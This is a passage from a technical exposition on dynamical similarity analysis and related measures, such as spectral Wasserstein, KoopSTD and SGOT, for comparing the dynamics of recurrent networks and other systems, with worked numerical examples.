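| Under $A$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Under $B$ | 1 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.49 |

Under $B$, the second coordinate feeds into the first, which grows before both decay. No rotation can remove this transient amplification, but the shear can. Alignment over the orthogonal group therefore compares transients as well as eigenvalues, according to PyPI.

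In the full method, however, whitening has already changed the coordinates before the alignment begins. Suppose that both systems receive independent noise of equal strength in each coordinate, and that we record them for a long time. Whitening rescales the two coordinates of $A$ separately and leaves the matrix as it was. But it turns $B$, apart from a rotation, into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.33 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

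and the distance from $A$ falls from 0.854 to 0.249. The reason is general. If the statistics of a recording do not change over time, every direction in whitened coordinates has the same variance at one step as at the next. A least-squares prediction cannot vary more than the quantity it predicts, so the fitted matrix cannot lengthen any state. DSA can still register some of the difference between $A$ and $B$, but the amplification itself is gone.

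Whitening helps in an example from Ostrow and Murphy. They simulate a noisy system that rotates by 0.1 radians per step, and a second that does the same in coordinates stretched fourfold along one axis, which makes its path oval. The best orthogonal alignment of the two matrices would leave a distance of 0.31 without whitening, but the DSA score with whitening and a single delay is about 0.001. A third system, a random walk that is also oval but does not rotate, scores about 0.10 against both.

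The score is 0.10 because the matrix of the random walk is 0.9 times the identity, and the angular distance between a multiple of the identity and a rotation by $\theta$ is exactly $\theta$, which here is 0.1 radians. The score does not measure the other difference between the systems, which is that the walk is pulled back towards the origin by 10% at each step and the rotating systems are not.

### Finding the best alignment

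For ordinary Procrustes distance, a singular value decomposition gives the best rotation directly. Expanding the square in the DSA distance shows why the same approach fails here:

$$\|A_1 - CA_2C^\top\|_F^2 = \|A_1\|_F^2 + \|A_2\|_F^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(A_1^\top CA_2C^\top).$$

The best $C$ maximizes the trace, which contains $C$ twice rather than once, as in the ordinary problem. Except in special cases such as symmetric matrices, this problem has no closed-form solution, so the software has to search for the best $C$.

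The search over $C$ is non-convex, so an algorithm that improves the alignment in small steps can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Any orthogonal $C$ gives a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so an incomplete search can overstate the distance between two systems but cannot understate it. The resulting scores can also violate the triangle inequality, since the proof applies only to exact minima.

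*Beyond Geometry* uses the Cayley transform to keep $C$ orthogonal during the search:

$$C = (I - S)(I + S)^{-1}, \qquad S^\top = -S.$$

Every antisymmetric matrix $S$ gives an orthogonal $C$, so the optimizer can change the free entries of $S$ without constraint. In two dimensions, $S$ has one free entry $s$, and $C$ is a rotation by $2\arctan s$. At rank 100, $S$ has 4,950 free entries.

In Ostrow and Murphy's code, a small neural network generates $S$, and its weights are adjusted by Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The alignment routine takes 200 steps by default, but the routine that runs all of DSA raises the default to 1,500. The package's PyPI page includes advice to experiment with the optimization settings.

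Gallier (2018), in *Remarks on the Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices*, points out that the Cayley transform cannot produce rotations with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half turn in the plane, or any orthogonal matrix with determinant −1, such as a reflection. The missing rotations matter little, because the transform can come arbitrarily close to them. Omitting the matrices with determinant −1 is more serious, because no continuous path connects them to the rotations.

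For example, suppose the states of two networks circle by 45 degrees per step, one clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Rotating the plane does not change the direction in which a state circles, so a search over rotations alone returns a distance of 2. A reflection reverses the direction and brings the distance to zero. Exchanging two neurons is a reflection, and the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so the difference in direction has no meaning.

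To cover these cases, Ostrow and Murphy's code runs the search twice. For the second run, it swaps the first two rows of one matrix, then its first two columns, and it keeps the better result. One swap is enough because every orthogonal matrix with determinant −1 is a rotation combined with that swap. In odd dimensions, rotations alone would be enough, because $C$ and $-C$ produce the same $CAC^\top$ and one of them always has determinant +1.

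Gallier describes another remedy, multiplying the Cayley transform by a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones. Every orthogonal matrix can be written this way. *A Constructive Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices and Applications to Optimization* (2026) gives an efficient way to find suitable signs for a known matrix. In DSA the best $C$ is unknown at the start, so the software would still have to try at least one choice of signs for each possible determinant.

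### Faster solvers

Comparing many networks requires one fit for each recording but one alignment for each pair. For the 2,880 networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on each task, that would be more than four million alignments, which would take 48 days at one second each.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) introduces fastDSA, which speeds up the alignment and chooses the rank automatically. Its three solvers (penalty, Riemannian and Landing) differ in how they keep $C$ orthogonal. Ablin and Peyré (2021) introduced the Landing algorithm in *Fast and accurate optimization on the orthogonal manifold without retraction* and compared it with the other two approaches on general problems.

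A penalty method lets $C$ be any matrix but penalizes departures from orthogonality with a term such as $\frac{\lambda}{4}\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$. Each step takes little computation, but the final $C$ is usually not exactly orthogonal, which can bias the distance downwards. In one dimension, the true distance between 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.3, because an orthogonal $C$ can only be 1 or −1. With $\lambda = 1$, minimizing the squared distance plus the penalty gives $C^2 = 0.73$, which shrinks 0.8 to 0.58 and leaves an apparent distance of only 0.08. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the bias.

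A Riemannian method takes a step in a direction tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, then uses an operation called a retraction to return to the set. The result is always orthogonal up to rounding errors. But every retraction involves a computationally intensive operation, such as inverting a matrix or taking its square root. Ablin and Peyré prove that no polynomial formula can serve as a retraction, so retractions can't be computed by matrix multiplication alone. The Cayley approach requires a similar amount of computation, since it solves a system of linear equations at each step.

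The Landing algorithm avoids retractions without settling for an approximately orthogonal answer. Let $G$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of the squared distance with respect to the entries of $C$, and let $\psi = \frac{1}{2}(GC^\top - CG^\top)$. Each step replaces $C$ with

$$C - \eta\left[\psi C + \lambda(CC^\top - I)C\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term in the brackets improves the alignment, and the second pulls $C$ towards the orthogonal matrices. The two terms are always perpendicular. If $C$ is invertible, they cancel only when $C$ is exactly orthogonal and no small rotation would improve the alignment to first order. This holds for any positive $\lambda$, so the algorithm can drift away from the orthogonal matrices on the way but lands on them at the end.

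Once the derivatives are known, a Landing step needs three matrix multiplications and a penalty step needs two. Ablin and Peyré found that a Landing step was about eight times as fast as a step with a retraction on a graphics processor. The saving matters most when the retraction, rather than calculating the derivatives, takes most of the time.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* reports that fastDSA is at least ten times as fast as earlier methods. A tenfold speedup would reduce the 48 days in the example to about five.

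A fast solver is of little use if it stops at a poor alignment, and for most pairs of matrices the true minimum is unknown. Before using a solver on real recordings, an analyst can test it on pairs that an orthogonal matrix is known to align exactly, such as $A$ and $QAQ^\top$ for an orthogonal $Q$. The true distance between them is zero, so any higher score is solver error. If the solver keeps $C$ orthogonal, repeating the search from several starting points and keeping the lowest score can guard against such errors.

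## Networks whose geometry and dynamics disagree

Geometric and dynamical measures often agree, because networks with different dynamics usually differ in geometry too. Testing whether DSA detects anything that Procrustes distance misses therefore requires cases in which the two should disagree. *Beyond Geometry* uses four such cases. In two, the geometry varies while the dynamics stay equivalent, so a dynamical measure should show little difference. In the other two, the dynamics change. Both kinds of case are needed, because a measure that gave every pair of networks the same score would pass the first two.

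### Memory networks with the same fixed points

One of these experiments starts from a discrepancy that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found among networks they had trained to remember three bits. Under SVCCA, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and a trained network was sometimes closer to an untrained network of the same architecture than to a trained network of another. They then reduced each network to a graph with one node for each fixed point. To draw the connections, they started the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and counted how often it ended up at each of the others. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

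*Beyond Geometry* uses Procrustes distance and DSA to compare 240 networks trained on the same task. Procrustes distance clustered the networks by architecture, but a classifier given the DSA scores identified a network's architecture little better than chance. Architecture therefore clearly affects the shape of the activity but has little effect on the fitted operators, which is consistent with the fixed-point graphs.

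The result is weaker evidence that DSA detected the eight memories. As shown earlier, a closed set of continuous observables cannot distinguish the stable states of such a network, so a finite linear model can only approximate them. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, found a related problem when they aligned pairs of nonlinear networks that differed only by a linear change of coordinates. Some alignments matched the linear approximations at the origin very well but misplaced the other fixed points. Detecting this error requires a map between the two state spaces, which DSA does not supply.

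The claim that all the networks share the same dynamics also has limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points. Their graphs show where the activity goes but not how fast. DSA is sensitive to speed, so the classifier could have succeeded if each architecture had its own typical decay rates. Its failure suggests that any such differences were small or inconsistent.

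### Decision circuits with the same average activity

The opposite case uses three small models of decision-making that Galgali and colleagues published in 2023. Each model accumulates evidence for one of two options. The first is bistable, with one stable state for each choice, so a small lead for either option grows. The second has a line attractor, which preserves the lead. The third has a single stable fixed point, so the lead decays. Their inputs were tuned so that the models' average trajectories matched. DSA separated the models almost perfectly, but Procrustes distance did not.

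A one-variable version shows how the tuning works and why noise defeats it. Let the activity follow

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise that differs from trial to trial. Values of $a$ equal to 1.1, 1 and 0.9 stand for growth, preservation and leak. Suppose that we want the average activity to rise by 1 at each step, starting from zero. The input $u(t) = 1 + (1-a)t$ achieves this for any $a$. The leaky circuit gets an input that grows over time, and the unstable circuit gets one that shrinks. The three averages are then identical, so no analysis of the averages alone can recover $a$.

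Individual trials do contain this information. Let $d(t) = x(t) - t$ be the deviation of one trial from the average. Substituting it into the rule gives

$$d(t+1) = a\,d(t) + \varepsilon(t).$$

With the input cancelled out, a chance deviation shrinks, persists or grows according to the circuit's own dynamics, as it would if an experimenter had slightly perturbed the circuit.

The last two columns of the table show how this affects a linear fit. They give the coefficient from regressing $x(t+1)$ on $x(t)$ over ten steps of many trials, without subtracting the average first.

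| Circuit | $a$ | Variance across trials after 10 steps, noise SD 1 | Fitted coefficient, noise SD 1 | Fitted coefficient, noise SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.135 | 1.04 |
| Line attractor | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.136 | 1.07 |
| Unstable | 1.1 | 27.3 | 1.145 | 1.12 |

Without noise, all three coefficients would be 1.158, because the recordings would be identical. With noise, each coefficient is a weighted average of 1.158 and the true $a$, and the weight on $a$ increases with the variance across trials. More noise therefore makes these circuits easier to tell apart. Subtracting the average at each time step before fitting would recover $a$ itself, given enough trials.

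Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) warn in *InputDSA* that DSA may classify two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs, as the three decision models did. In the one-variable version, the difference in inputs cannot explain the separation, because the input affects only the average, and the averages match. In a nonlinear circuit, the input can also affect the deviations by moving the state into regions where they grow or shrink at different rates. The experiment does not test whether DSA recognizes one circuit as the same, as it should, when that circuit receives two different inputs.

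Procrustes distance is also a weak baseline here. The variances in the table differ by a factor of almost six, so a geometric measure that accounted for the spread of the trials could separate the circuits too. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues have developed such measures.

The ability of any measure to separate the three models must also depend on the models' parameters. Chen and colleagues slightly changed the weights of a line-attractor network to give it either one stable state or several, then made a stronger version of each change. They scored the similarity of all five systems after searching for the best nonlinear relabelling. The two systems with one stable state were almost perfectly similar to each other, as were the two with several. Similarity between these groups was much lower, but the line attractor was quite similar to both. It would therefore be hard to use DSA to distinguish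 a line attractor from a bistable or leaky circuit that was close enough to one. Arguably it should be hard, since the circuits would behave almost identically during a short trial.

### Why both delays and operators are needed

DSA differs from Procrustes distance by adding delays and by comparing fitted operators instead of states. *Beyond Geometry* tests whether both changes matter with an ablation, which removes parts of a method one at a time, on networks trained to produce sine waves. In the version of this task that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used, a constant input sets the frequency at which the network has to oscillate. The ablation showed that DSA needed both the delay embedding and the operator fit.

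A small example suggests why. Suppose that we record one neuron from each of two networks:

$$y_1 = \cos\theta + 0.5\cos2\theta, \qquad y_2 = \cos\theta + 0.2\cos2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ advances by 45 degrees per step. Both networks move around a closed loop in eight steps, and matching states with the same $\theta$ gives a conjugacy. Only the shapes of the waves differ.

Without delays, the fitted operator is a single number. Over whole cycles it is 0.57 for $y_1$ and 0.68 for $y_2$, so the networks appear to decay at different rates, although neither decays. If we use four delays but compare the delay vectors with Procrustes distance, the score is again above zero, because the wave shapes determine the arrangement of the delay vectors.

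With both steps, the DSA distance is zero. Four delays make each signal exactly linear, with eigenvalues at angles of ±45 and ±90 degrees. Whitening puts the two frequencies on an equal scale, and each fitted matrix becomes a pair of rotations, one by 45 degrees and one by 90. The zero distance depends on keeping all four dimensions. A lower rank could keep different frequencies in each network, and so create a distance between them, if the networks' strongest components had different frequencies.

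### Warping a ring

The two remaining cases use a ring attractor network to test whether DSA responds to topology. In one, the researchers progressively stretched and bent the ring without cutting it, so the warped network remained conjugate to the original. The Procrustes distance from the original grew with the warping, while the DSA score stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* reports the same invariance for fastDSA in a ring attractor network.

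Scores between 0.05 and 0.12 are small, but conjugate systems should score zero. For this network, a score of 0.1 is therefore not evidence of a change in topology, because warping alone can produce it.

Godara and colleagues ran a similar test on a different system and got the opposite result. They used the contractions with slopes 0.5 and 0.8 mentioned earlier, here on the interval from 0 to 1 with the fixed point at 0.5, and paired each with a copy relabelled by

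$$h(x) = x - \frac{a}{2\pi n}\sin\!\big(2\pi n(x - \tfrac12)\big).$$

The amplitude $a$ sets how strongly the relabelling distorts the interval, and $n$ sets how many times the distortion oscillates across it. The map is smooth and has a smooth inverse for any $a$ below 1, so each copy is smoothly conjugate to its original. Godara and colleagues simulated 50 trajectories per system, fitted operators to the delay vectors as DSA normally does, and divided the distance by the square root of the rank. This scaled distance was zero without distortion and rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 under substantial distortion. Changing the rank from 5 to 99 barely affected the unscaled distance, so keeping more dimensions did not solve the problem.

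These scores can't be compared directly with the ring's 0.05 to 0.12, because the systems and settings differ. Still, a smooth relabelling barely affects the score in one experiment and strongly affects it in the other. Godara and colleagues attribute their result to the truncation, which selects different observables for the original and the copy.

Truncation may do less damage on a ring because of the type of motion. If a state circulates steadily, its time course is a sum of sine waves, as in the ablation example. Sine waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over whole cycles, so truncation tends to keep or discard each frequency separately, and a moderate warp leaves the strongest ones in place. A contraction instead produces decaying terms such as $0.5^t$ and $0.25^t$, which have nearly the same shape (their cosine similarity as vectors is 0.96). The strongest patterns in such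 a recording are therefore mixtures of several terms, and a relabelling changes the mixtures. If this explanation is right, the ring experiment supports DSA's invariance only for sustained rotation, not for activity that settles to rest.

### Cutting a ring into a line

In the last case, the researchers gradually changed the connections, using a parameter $\alpha$, until the ring became a line. A measure that tracks topology should change little while the ring is intact and rise sharply when it breaks. DSA did this, jumping near $\alpha = 0.9$. In the fastDSA replication, the jump was nearer 0.7.

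If both scores detected the same topological event in the same kind of network, the event should appear at the same place in both. However, no score computed from fitted matrices can change discontinuously. The DSA distance changes by no more than the matrices do, and a finite recording of a network normally changes continuously with the network's connections. An apparent jump is therefore a steep rise, and its position can depend on the recording as well as on the network.

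Suppose that an input pushes the state around the ring at speed $\omega$ while the damaged connections create a barrier of strength $k$. A simple rule for the angle is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega - k\sin\theta.$$

The state slows down near the barrier but gets past it if $k$ is less than $\omega$, and it stops once $k$ reaches $\omega$. Two researchers who drove the same network at different speeds would therefore find this change at different values of $k$, for example at 1 with $\omega = 1$ and at 0.7 with $\omega = 0.7$. The result also depends on the length of the recording. With $\omega = 1$, a lap takes 6.3 units of time without a barrier, 14 when $k = 0.9$ and 45 when $k = 0.99$. In a recording of 40 units, the system with $k = 0.99$ would not complete a lap, so it would look like a line even though its state circulates.

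Without the input, the topology changes much earlier. Any $k$ above zero replaces the full circle of fixed points with only two, one stable and one unstable. Ring attractors are typically this fragile. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that almost any change to the connections destroys the continuous ring of fixed points. Small random changes to a six-neuron ring model left between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. The bump attractor model, another common design, becomes a true ring attractor only in the limit of a very large network. With $N$ neurons, even the undamaged network has only $N$ stable points spaced around the ring.

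Ságodi and colleagues also explain why such networks still behave like rings. If the original ring attracts nearby states strongly enough, a small enough change leaves a closed loop near it. Nearby states still move quickly onto this loop and then drift slowly along it. During a short recording, this drift is hard to distinguish from no movement. So Ságodi and Park (2025), in *Dynamical Archetype Analysis*, argue that researchers should compare behaviour over the time that matters for a task rather than in the long run. They also warn that keeping only some of the fitted modes, as DSA does, can hide limit cycles, bifurcations and multiple stable states.

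Differences in the input, the noise, the length of the recordings or the fitting procedure could each move the jump, so the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 does not prove that either experiment went wrong. The gap does mean that the position of a jump cannot be taken as the point where the topology changes. A steep rise in DSA as a parameter varies is a good place to look for a bifurcation, but confirming one requires locating the fixed points or testing whether the state can complete a lap. A single pair of recordings is even harder to interpret, because there is no curve to inspect and no general threshold that separates a warped ring from a broken one.

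### Tests by other groups

The four cases are useful because the right answer is known in advance, but the systems are small and the evidence is not very independent. Only the decision models came from another group. The researchers who proposed DSA trained the flip-flop networks and designed both ring tests, and they compared DSA mainly with Procrustes distance.

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, added CKA to the comparison and designed new tests. In one, they made two copies of a trajectory from the Lorenz system and added a different sample of noise to each. A score that is robust to noise should stay constant as the noise gets weaker. Over 1,400 comparisons, the score changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA. But the three scores have different scales, so DSA's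 smaller change does not by itself show that it is more robust. DSA also gave the highest dissimilarity of the three, although both copies contained the same trajectory. When they mixed in a second Lorenz trajectory and gradually removed it, all three scores fell almost linearly. They describe DSA's advantage in these tests as very slight.

The advantage was clearer in trained networks. Guilhot and colleagues trained a reference group of networks, without restrictions, on a compound task made up of simpler subtasks. Other groups practised some or all of the subtasks first. In most of these groups, the researchers then froze all but the input weights before training on the compound task. Earlier work by other researchers had shown that recurrent networks reuse the dynamics of subtasks to learn compound tasks. Networks that had practised all the subtasks should therefore be the most similar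 to the reference group, followed by those that had practised some of them, and then by untrained networks. With 72 networks in each group, only DSA produced this order.

DSA was also the only one of the three measures whose dissimilarity scores tended to rise with the difference in task accuracy. The relationship was statistically strong, but DSA accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Guilhot and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture and training settings, so their experiment does not test whether DSA ignores architecture, as the flip-flop result suggests it does. They also did not establish why Procrustes distance and CKA failed.

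Two of the original test problems have since become benchmarks for newer measures. In *KoopSTD*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a measure based on the eigenvalues of the fitted operator, and they report that it has advantages over existing measures. Their test data include noisy two-dimensional models of decision-making and the hidden states of networks trained on the flip-flop task, along with Lorenz trajectories generated with different parameter values. They score each measure with the silhouette coefficient, which compares the distances within a group of systems with the distances to the nearest other group. This is stricter than checking whether a classifier can separate the groups, because a classifier can succeed even when the groups are close together.

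## Distances between operator spectra

DSA compares every entry of two fitted matrices, so it has to search for the best alignment before it can measure a distance. An operator's eigenvalues, which make up its spectrum, do not depend on the choice of basis, so they can be compared without alignment. Comparing them is also justified in theory, because the Koopman operators of conjugate systems have the same eigenvalues when the permitted observables correspond.

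### Matching two sets of eigenvalues

The usual way to compare spectra is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving one distribution onto another. For two spectra with $r$ eigenvalues each, every eigenvalue gets a weight of $1/r$, and the distance is

$$W_p = \min_\pi \left( \frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} |\lambda_i - \mu_{\pi(i)}|^p \right)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the eigenvalues. The power $p$ is usually 1 or 2.

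Suppose that one system has the eigenvalues 0.9 and $0.6 \pm 0.6i$, and another has 0.5 and $0.6 \pm 0.3i$. These are the distances between individual eigenvalues:

| | $0.5$ | $0.6+0.3i$ | $0.6-0.3i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9$ | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| $0.6+0.6i$ | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| $0.6-0.6i$ | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The best pairing is along the diagonal, so $W_1 = (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3 = 0.33$. If we paired 0.9 with $0.6+0.3i$ instead, we would have to pair $0.6+0.6i$ with 0.5, and the average would rise to 0.44.

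Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, points out that finding this pairing is a linear assignment problem, which known algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time. DSA's search is non-convex and has no such guarantee.

The two approaches give the same answer, up to a scale factor, when the fitted matrices are normal. Glaz credits this result to *Beyond Geometry*. A matrix is normal if $AA^\top = A^\top A$, which means its eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to one another. Symmetric matrices and rotations are examples. If the two systems above had normal matrices, the DSA distance would be $\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.30^2} = 0.58$, which is $\sqrt{3}$ times $W_2$. For real matrices, the best pairing must also keep complex-conjugate pairs together, as it does here. Whitening turns the matrix of a steady oscillation into a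 set of rotations, so there is little reason to prefer DSA for such systems.

For other matrices, the eigenvalue distance can miss differences that DSA detects. It is zero for any two matrices with the same eigenvalues, including the pair in the earlier shear example, whose DSA distance was 0.854. It is therefore a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between different objects.

### Older distances between systems

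Engineers measured distances between linear systems long before neuroscientists did. Germain, Flamary and colleagues (2025), in *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein Metric for Operator Representations of Dynamical Systems*, note that the early metrics took too much computation for most machine learning applications. A more practical alternative was the distance that Martin proposed in 2000 for ARMA models, which predict a signal from its own past and from past noise. Other researchers later extended it to linear systems with hidden states. For two systems that each have one eigenvalue, $a$ and $b$, Martin's distance is

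$$d = \sqrt{\ln \frac{(1-ab)^2}{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

This distance is 0.54 for the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, but 1.5 for 0.69 and 0.99, although both pairs are 0.3 apart. The same gap between eigenvalues therefore gives a larger distance when the systems decay slowly. This is reasonable, because an activity pattern with eigenvalue 0.99 lasts far longer than one with 0.69. But the distance becomes infinite when one eigenvalue reaches 1 and the other does not, so it is unsuitable for activity that never decays.

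In 2004 Mezić and Banaszuk used the Koopman operator to extend such comparisons to nonlinear systems. Their method multiplies an observable by a wave of a chosen frequency and averages the product over time. The average is large only if the observable oscillates at that frequency. Glaz considers the method well suited to experiments with few measurements, because one observable is enough. The method originally compared only long-run behaviour, but in 2016 Mezić extended it to systems that lose energy and to finite times.

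In 2018, Ishikawa and colleagues introduced a kernel metric that compares the subspaces containing each system's observable output over time, which is also one way to define Martin's distance. According to Germain and colleagues, the metric's score depends on where the trajectories start, so two recordings of the same network from different initial states could appear to differ. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, published in 2024, applied the Wasserstein distance to Koopman eigenvalues.

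### Matrices of different sizes

In a 2024 workshop paper, Kamiya, Kitazono and Oizumi criticized DSA for violating the triangle inequality when the fitted matrices differ in size and for failing to cluster Lorenz systems by their parameter values.

The triangle inequality can fail if an analyst pads the smaller matrix in each pair with zeros. For example, let $A_1 = (0.8)$ and $A_3 = (-0.8)$ be single numbers, and let $A_2$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0.4 and −0.4. The DSA distance between $A_1$ and $A_3$ is 1.6, but each is only 0.57 from $A_2$, so the path through $A_2$ is shorter than the direct one. Padding all three matrices to the same size restores the inequality by reducing the direct distance to 1.13, but then the distance between two systems depends on which others the analyst includes.

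The Wasserstein distance does not require padding, because it can split weight between eigenvalues. Half the weight of the single eigenvalue 0.8 moves to 0.4 and half to −0.4, an average distance of 0.8. The average distance is also 0.8 for the single eigenvalue −0.8, so the route through $A_2$ has length 1.6, the same as the direct distance.

### Two systems with the same eigenvalues

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* draws on the workshop paper for a rival method that it calls kwDSA, which fits the operator with kernel DMD and compares eigenvalues by Wasserstein distance. To show what this method might miss, the researchers constructed two systems. System A is

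$$\dot x = -\alpha x + \varepsilon xy, \qquad \dot y = -\beta y - \varepsilon x^2,$$

and system B is

$$\dot x = -\mu x + \kappa y - \varepsilon x^2, \qquad \dot y = \kappa x - \mu y - \varepsilon y^2.$$

Systems A and B both have a stable fixed point at the origin, and $\varepsilon$ is small. With $\mu = (\alpha+\beta)/2$ and a suitable $\kappa$, the linear parts of both systems have eigenvalues $-\alpha$ and $-\beta$. The eigenvectors of A lie along the axes, and those of B lie along the diagonals.

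The researchers simulated the systems from starting points near the origin and mapped the recordings by their pairwise distances. All three versions of fastDSA separated A from B, but kwDSA separated them poorly. FastDSA was also more accurate at separating them across a range of simulation parameters.

They attribute the difference to the eigenvectors, but the example does not support this. The linear parts of A and B are symmetric matrices that differ only by a 45-degree rotation, and DSA ignores rotations. If fastDSA separates the systems, the difference must come from the nonlinear terms, the states that the trajectories visited, or errors in the fit.

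It is also doubtful that the systems should count as different. A classical theorem of Poincaré shows that each is smoothly conjugate to its linear part near the origin, unless one decay rate is a whole-number multiple of the other. A and B are then smoothly conjugate to each other in that region, so a measure of smooth conjugacy should give them a distance of zero. The sensitivity that counts in fastDSA's favour here may be the same one that Godara and colleagues criticized in DSA, which gave high scores to smoothly relabelled contractions. The sheared matrices would be a cleaner test because no rotation aligns them.

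A second experiment repeated the change from ring to line attractor with white noise added to the recorded activity, at signal-to-noise ratios of 855, 213, 8.3 and 0.6. FastDSA detected the change at every noise level. kwDSA's response was weaker from the start and deteriorated as the noise increased.

Eigenvalues can indeed be fragile. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

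has 0.5 as a double eigenvalue. If noise changes the zero to 0.01, the eigenvalues become 0.6 and 0.4, a shift ten times as large as the error. The DSA distance can change by at most 0.01. However, kwDSA and fastDSA also fit their operators differently, so the experiment does not establish that comparing eigenvalues caused the loss of sensitivity.

### Separating timescales and removing spurious eigenvalues

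KoopSTD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, still compares spectra but is designed to estimate them more reliably. Neural activity often combines fast and slow components, and one problem KoopSTD addresses is that truncation may discard a fast oscillation if a slow drift has a much larger amplitude.

KoopSTD therefore begins with a short-time Fourier transform, which divides the recording into short windows and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each. It then applies DMD to these measurements, where fast and slow components occupy separate coordinates. A longer window can distinguish closer frequencies but locates changes in activity less precisely in time. A half-second window, for example, cannot distinguish frequencies less than about 2 Hz apart.

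The other problem is that some eigenvalues of a fitted matrix may be spurious. KoopSTD removes those that fail a residual test. For a candidate eigenfunction $\varphi$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the standard residual is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t |\varphi(x_{t+1}) - \lambda\varphi(x_t)|^2}{\sum_t |\varphi(x_t)|^2}}.$$

A true eigenfunction has a residual of zero. In the earlier example of the angle that doubles at each step, with $\cos\theta, \dots, \cos10\theta$ as the dictionary, the fit returns $\cos10\theta$ as an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0, because its next value, $\cos20\theta$, is outside the dictionary. Its residual is 1, so the error is as large as the function, and a residual test would reject it. The test would reject every eigenvalue in this example and leave nothing to compare. In less extreme cases, the threshold determines how much of each spectrum enters the comparison.

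According to Zhang and colleagues, the score does not change when the activity is rotated, its channels are reordered, or all of it is rescaled by the same factor. In the benchmarks described earlier, KoopSTD separated the groups of systems better than existing measures did, as scored by the silhouette coefficient. For each system the coefficient is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to systems in the same group and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, then $s = 0.6$. Multiplying all distances by ten leaves $s$ the same, so the coefficient allows a fair comparison between measures with different scales. On the Lorenz data, the researchers also tested the contributions of the Fourier step and the residual test separately.

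Zhang and colleagues also applied KoopSTD to language models and to brain scans of people listening to stories. In the scans, the similarities between auditory areas matched an anatomical map based on myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The match is encouraging because the map comes from an independent kind of measurement, although areas with similar anatomy may also be close together or receive similar input.

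### Moving eigenvalues together with their eigenspaces

Germain and colleagues restore the information that eigenvalue distances discard. Their Spectral-Grassmann metric, SGOT, represents a system as a distribution over pairs. Each pair $(\lambda, V)$ consists of an eigenvalue and a subspace built from its left and right eigenfunctions. The cost of moving one pair onto another is

$$\eta\,|\lambda - \lambda'| + (1-\eta)\,\|P_V - P_{V'}\|,$$

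where $P_V$ is the orthogonal projection onto $V$, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The Wasserstein distance with this cost is a true metric on diagonalizable operators up to a given rank. A distance of zero therefore means that the operators are identical.

The eigenvalues in this formula are rates per second, not factors per time step. A 1 Hz oscillation advances by 1.8 degrees per step when sampled 200 times a second and by 3.6 degrees when sampled 100 times, so its discrete eigenvalue differs between the two. Taking the logarithm of either eigenvalue and dividing by the time step gives $2\pi i$ per second. This makes the metric independent of the sampling rate, provided sampling is fast enough to capture the oscillation. An ordinary eigenvalue distance could use the same conversion.

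SGOT requires both systems to have the same state space, which is a serious limitation for comparing neural networks. Suppose two neurons decay by factors of 0.5 and 0.8 in one network, and by 0.8 and 0.5 in the other. Swapping the neurons makes the networks identical, so both DSA and the eigenvalue distance are zero. With $\eta = 0.5$ and one step per second, the SGOT distance is 0.24. SGOT is therefore suitable only when the channels correspond, as when the same sensors record both systems.

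The benchmarks meet this condition. Germain and colleagues fitted an operator to each recording in 14 public datasets and classified the recordings by their nearest neighbours. SGOT had the highest average accuracy on all 14. Five of the results show how much each kind of information contributed:

| Dataset | Classes | Eigenvalues only | Eigenspaces only | SGOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket | 12 | 11% | 63% | 85% |
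| BasicMotions | 4 | 35% | 80% | 93% |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 34% | 78% | 93% |
| Handwriting | 26 | 5% | 21% | 42% |
| Heartbeat | 2 | 69% | 70% | 73% |

On Cricket, the eigenvalues alone did little better than guessing, which would be right about 8% of the time. This is probably because different movements can have the same rhythm but involve different sensors, and only the eigenspaces record which sensors are involved. The eigenspaces would lose this advantage between networks whose neurons are not matched. The comparison did not include DSA, and Martin's distance could not be computed on six of the datasets.

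One simulation combined oscillations at 0.5 and 1 Hz and gradually changed the frequency or decay rate of the faster one. SGOT grew almost linearly with either change, whereas the other measures tended to level off, and some rose and fell.

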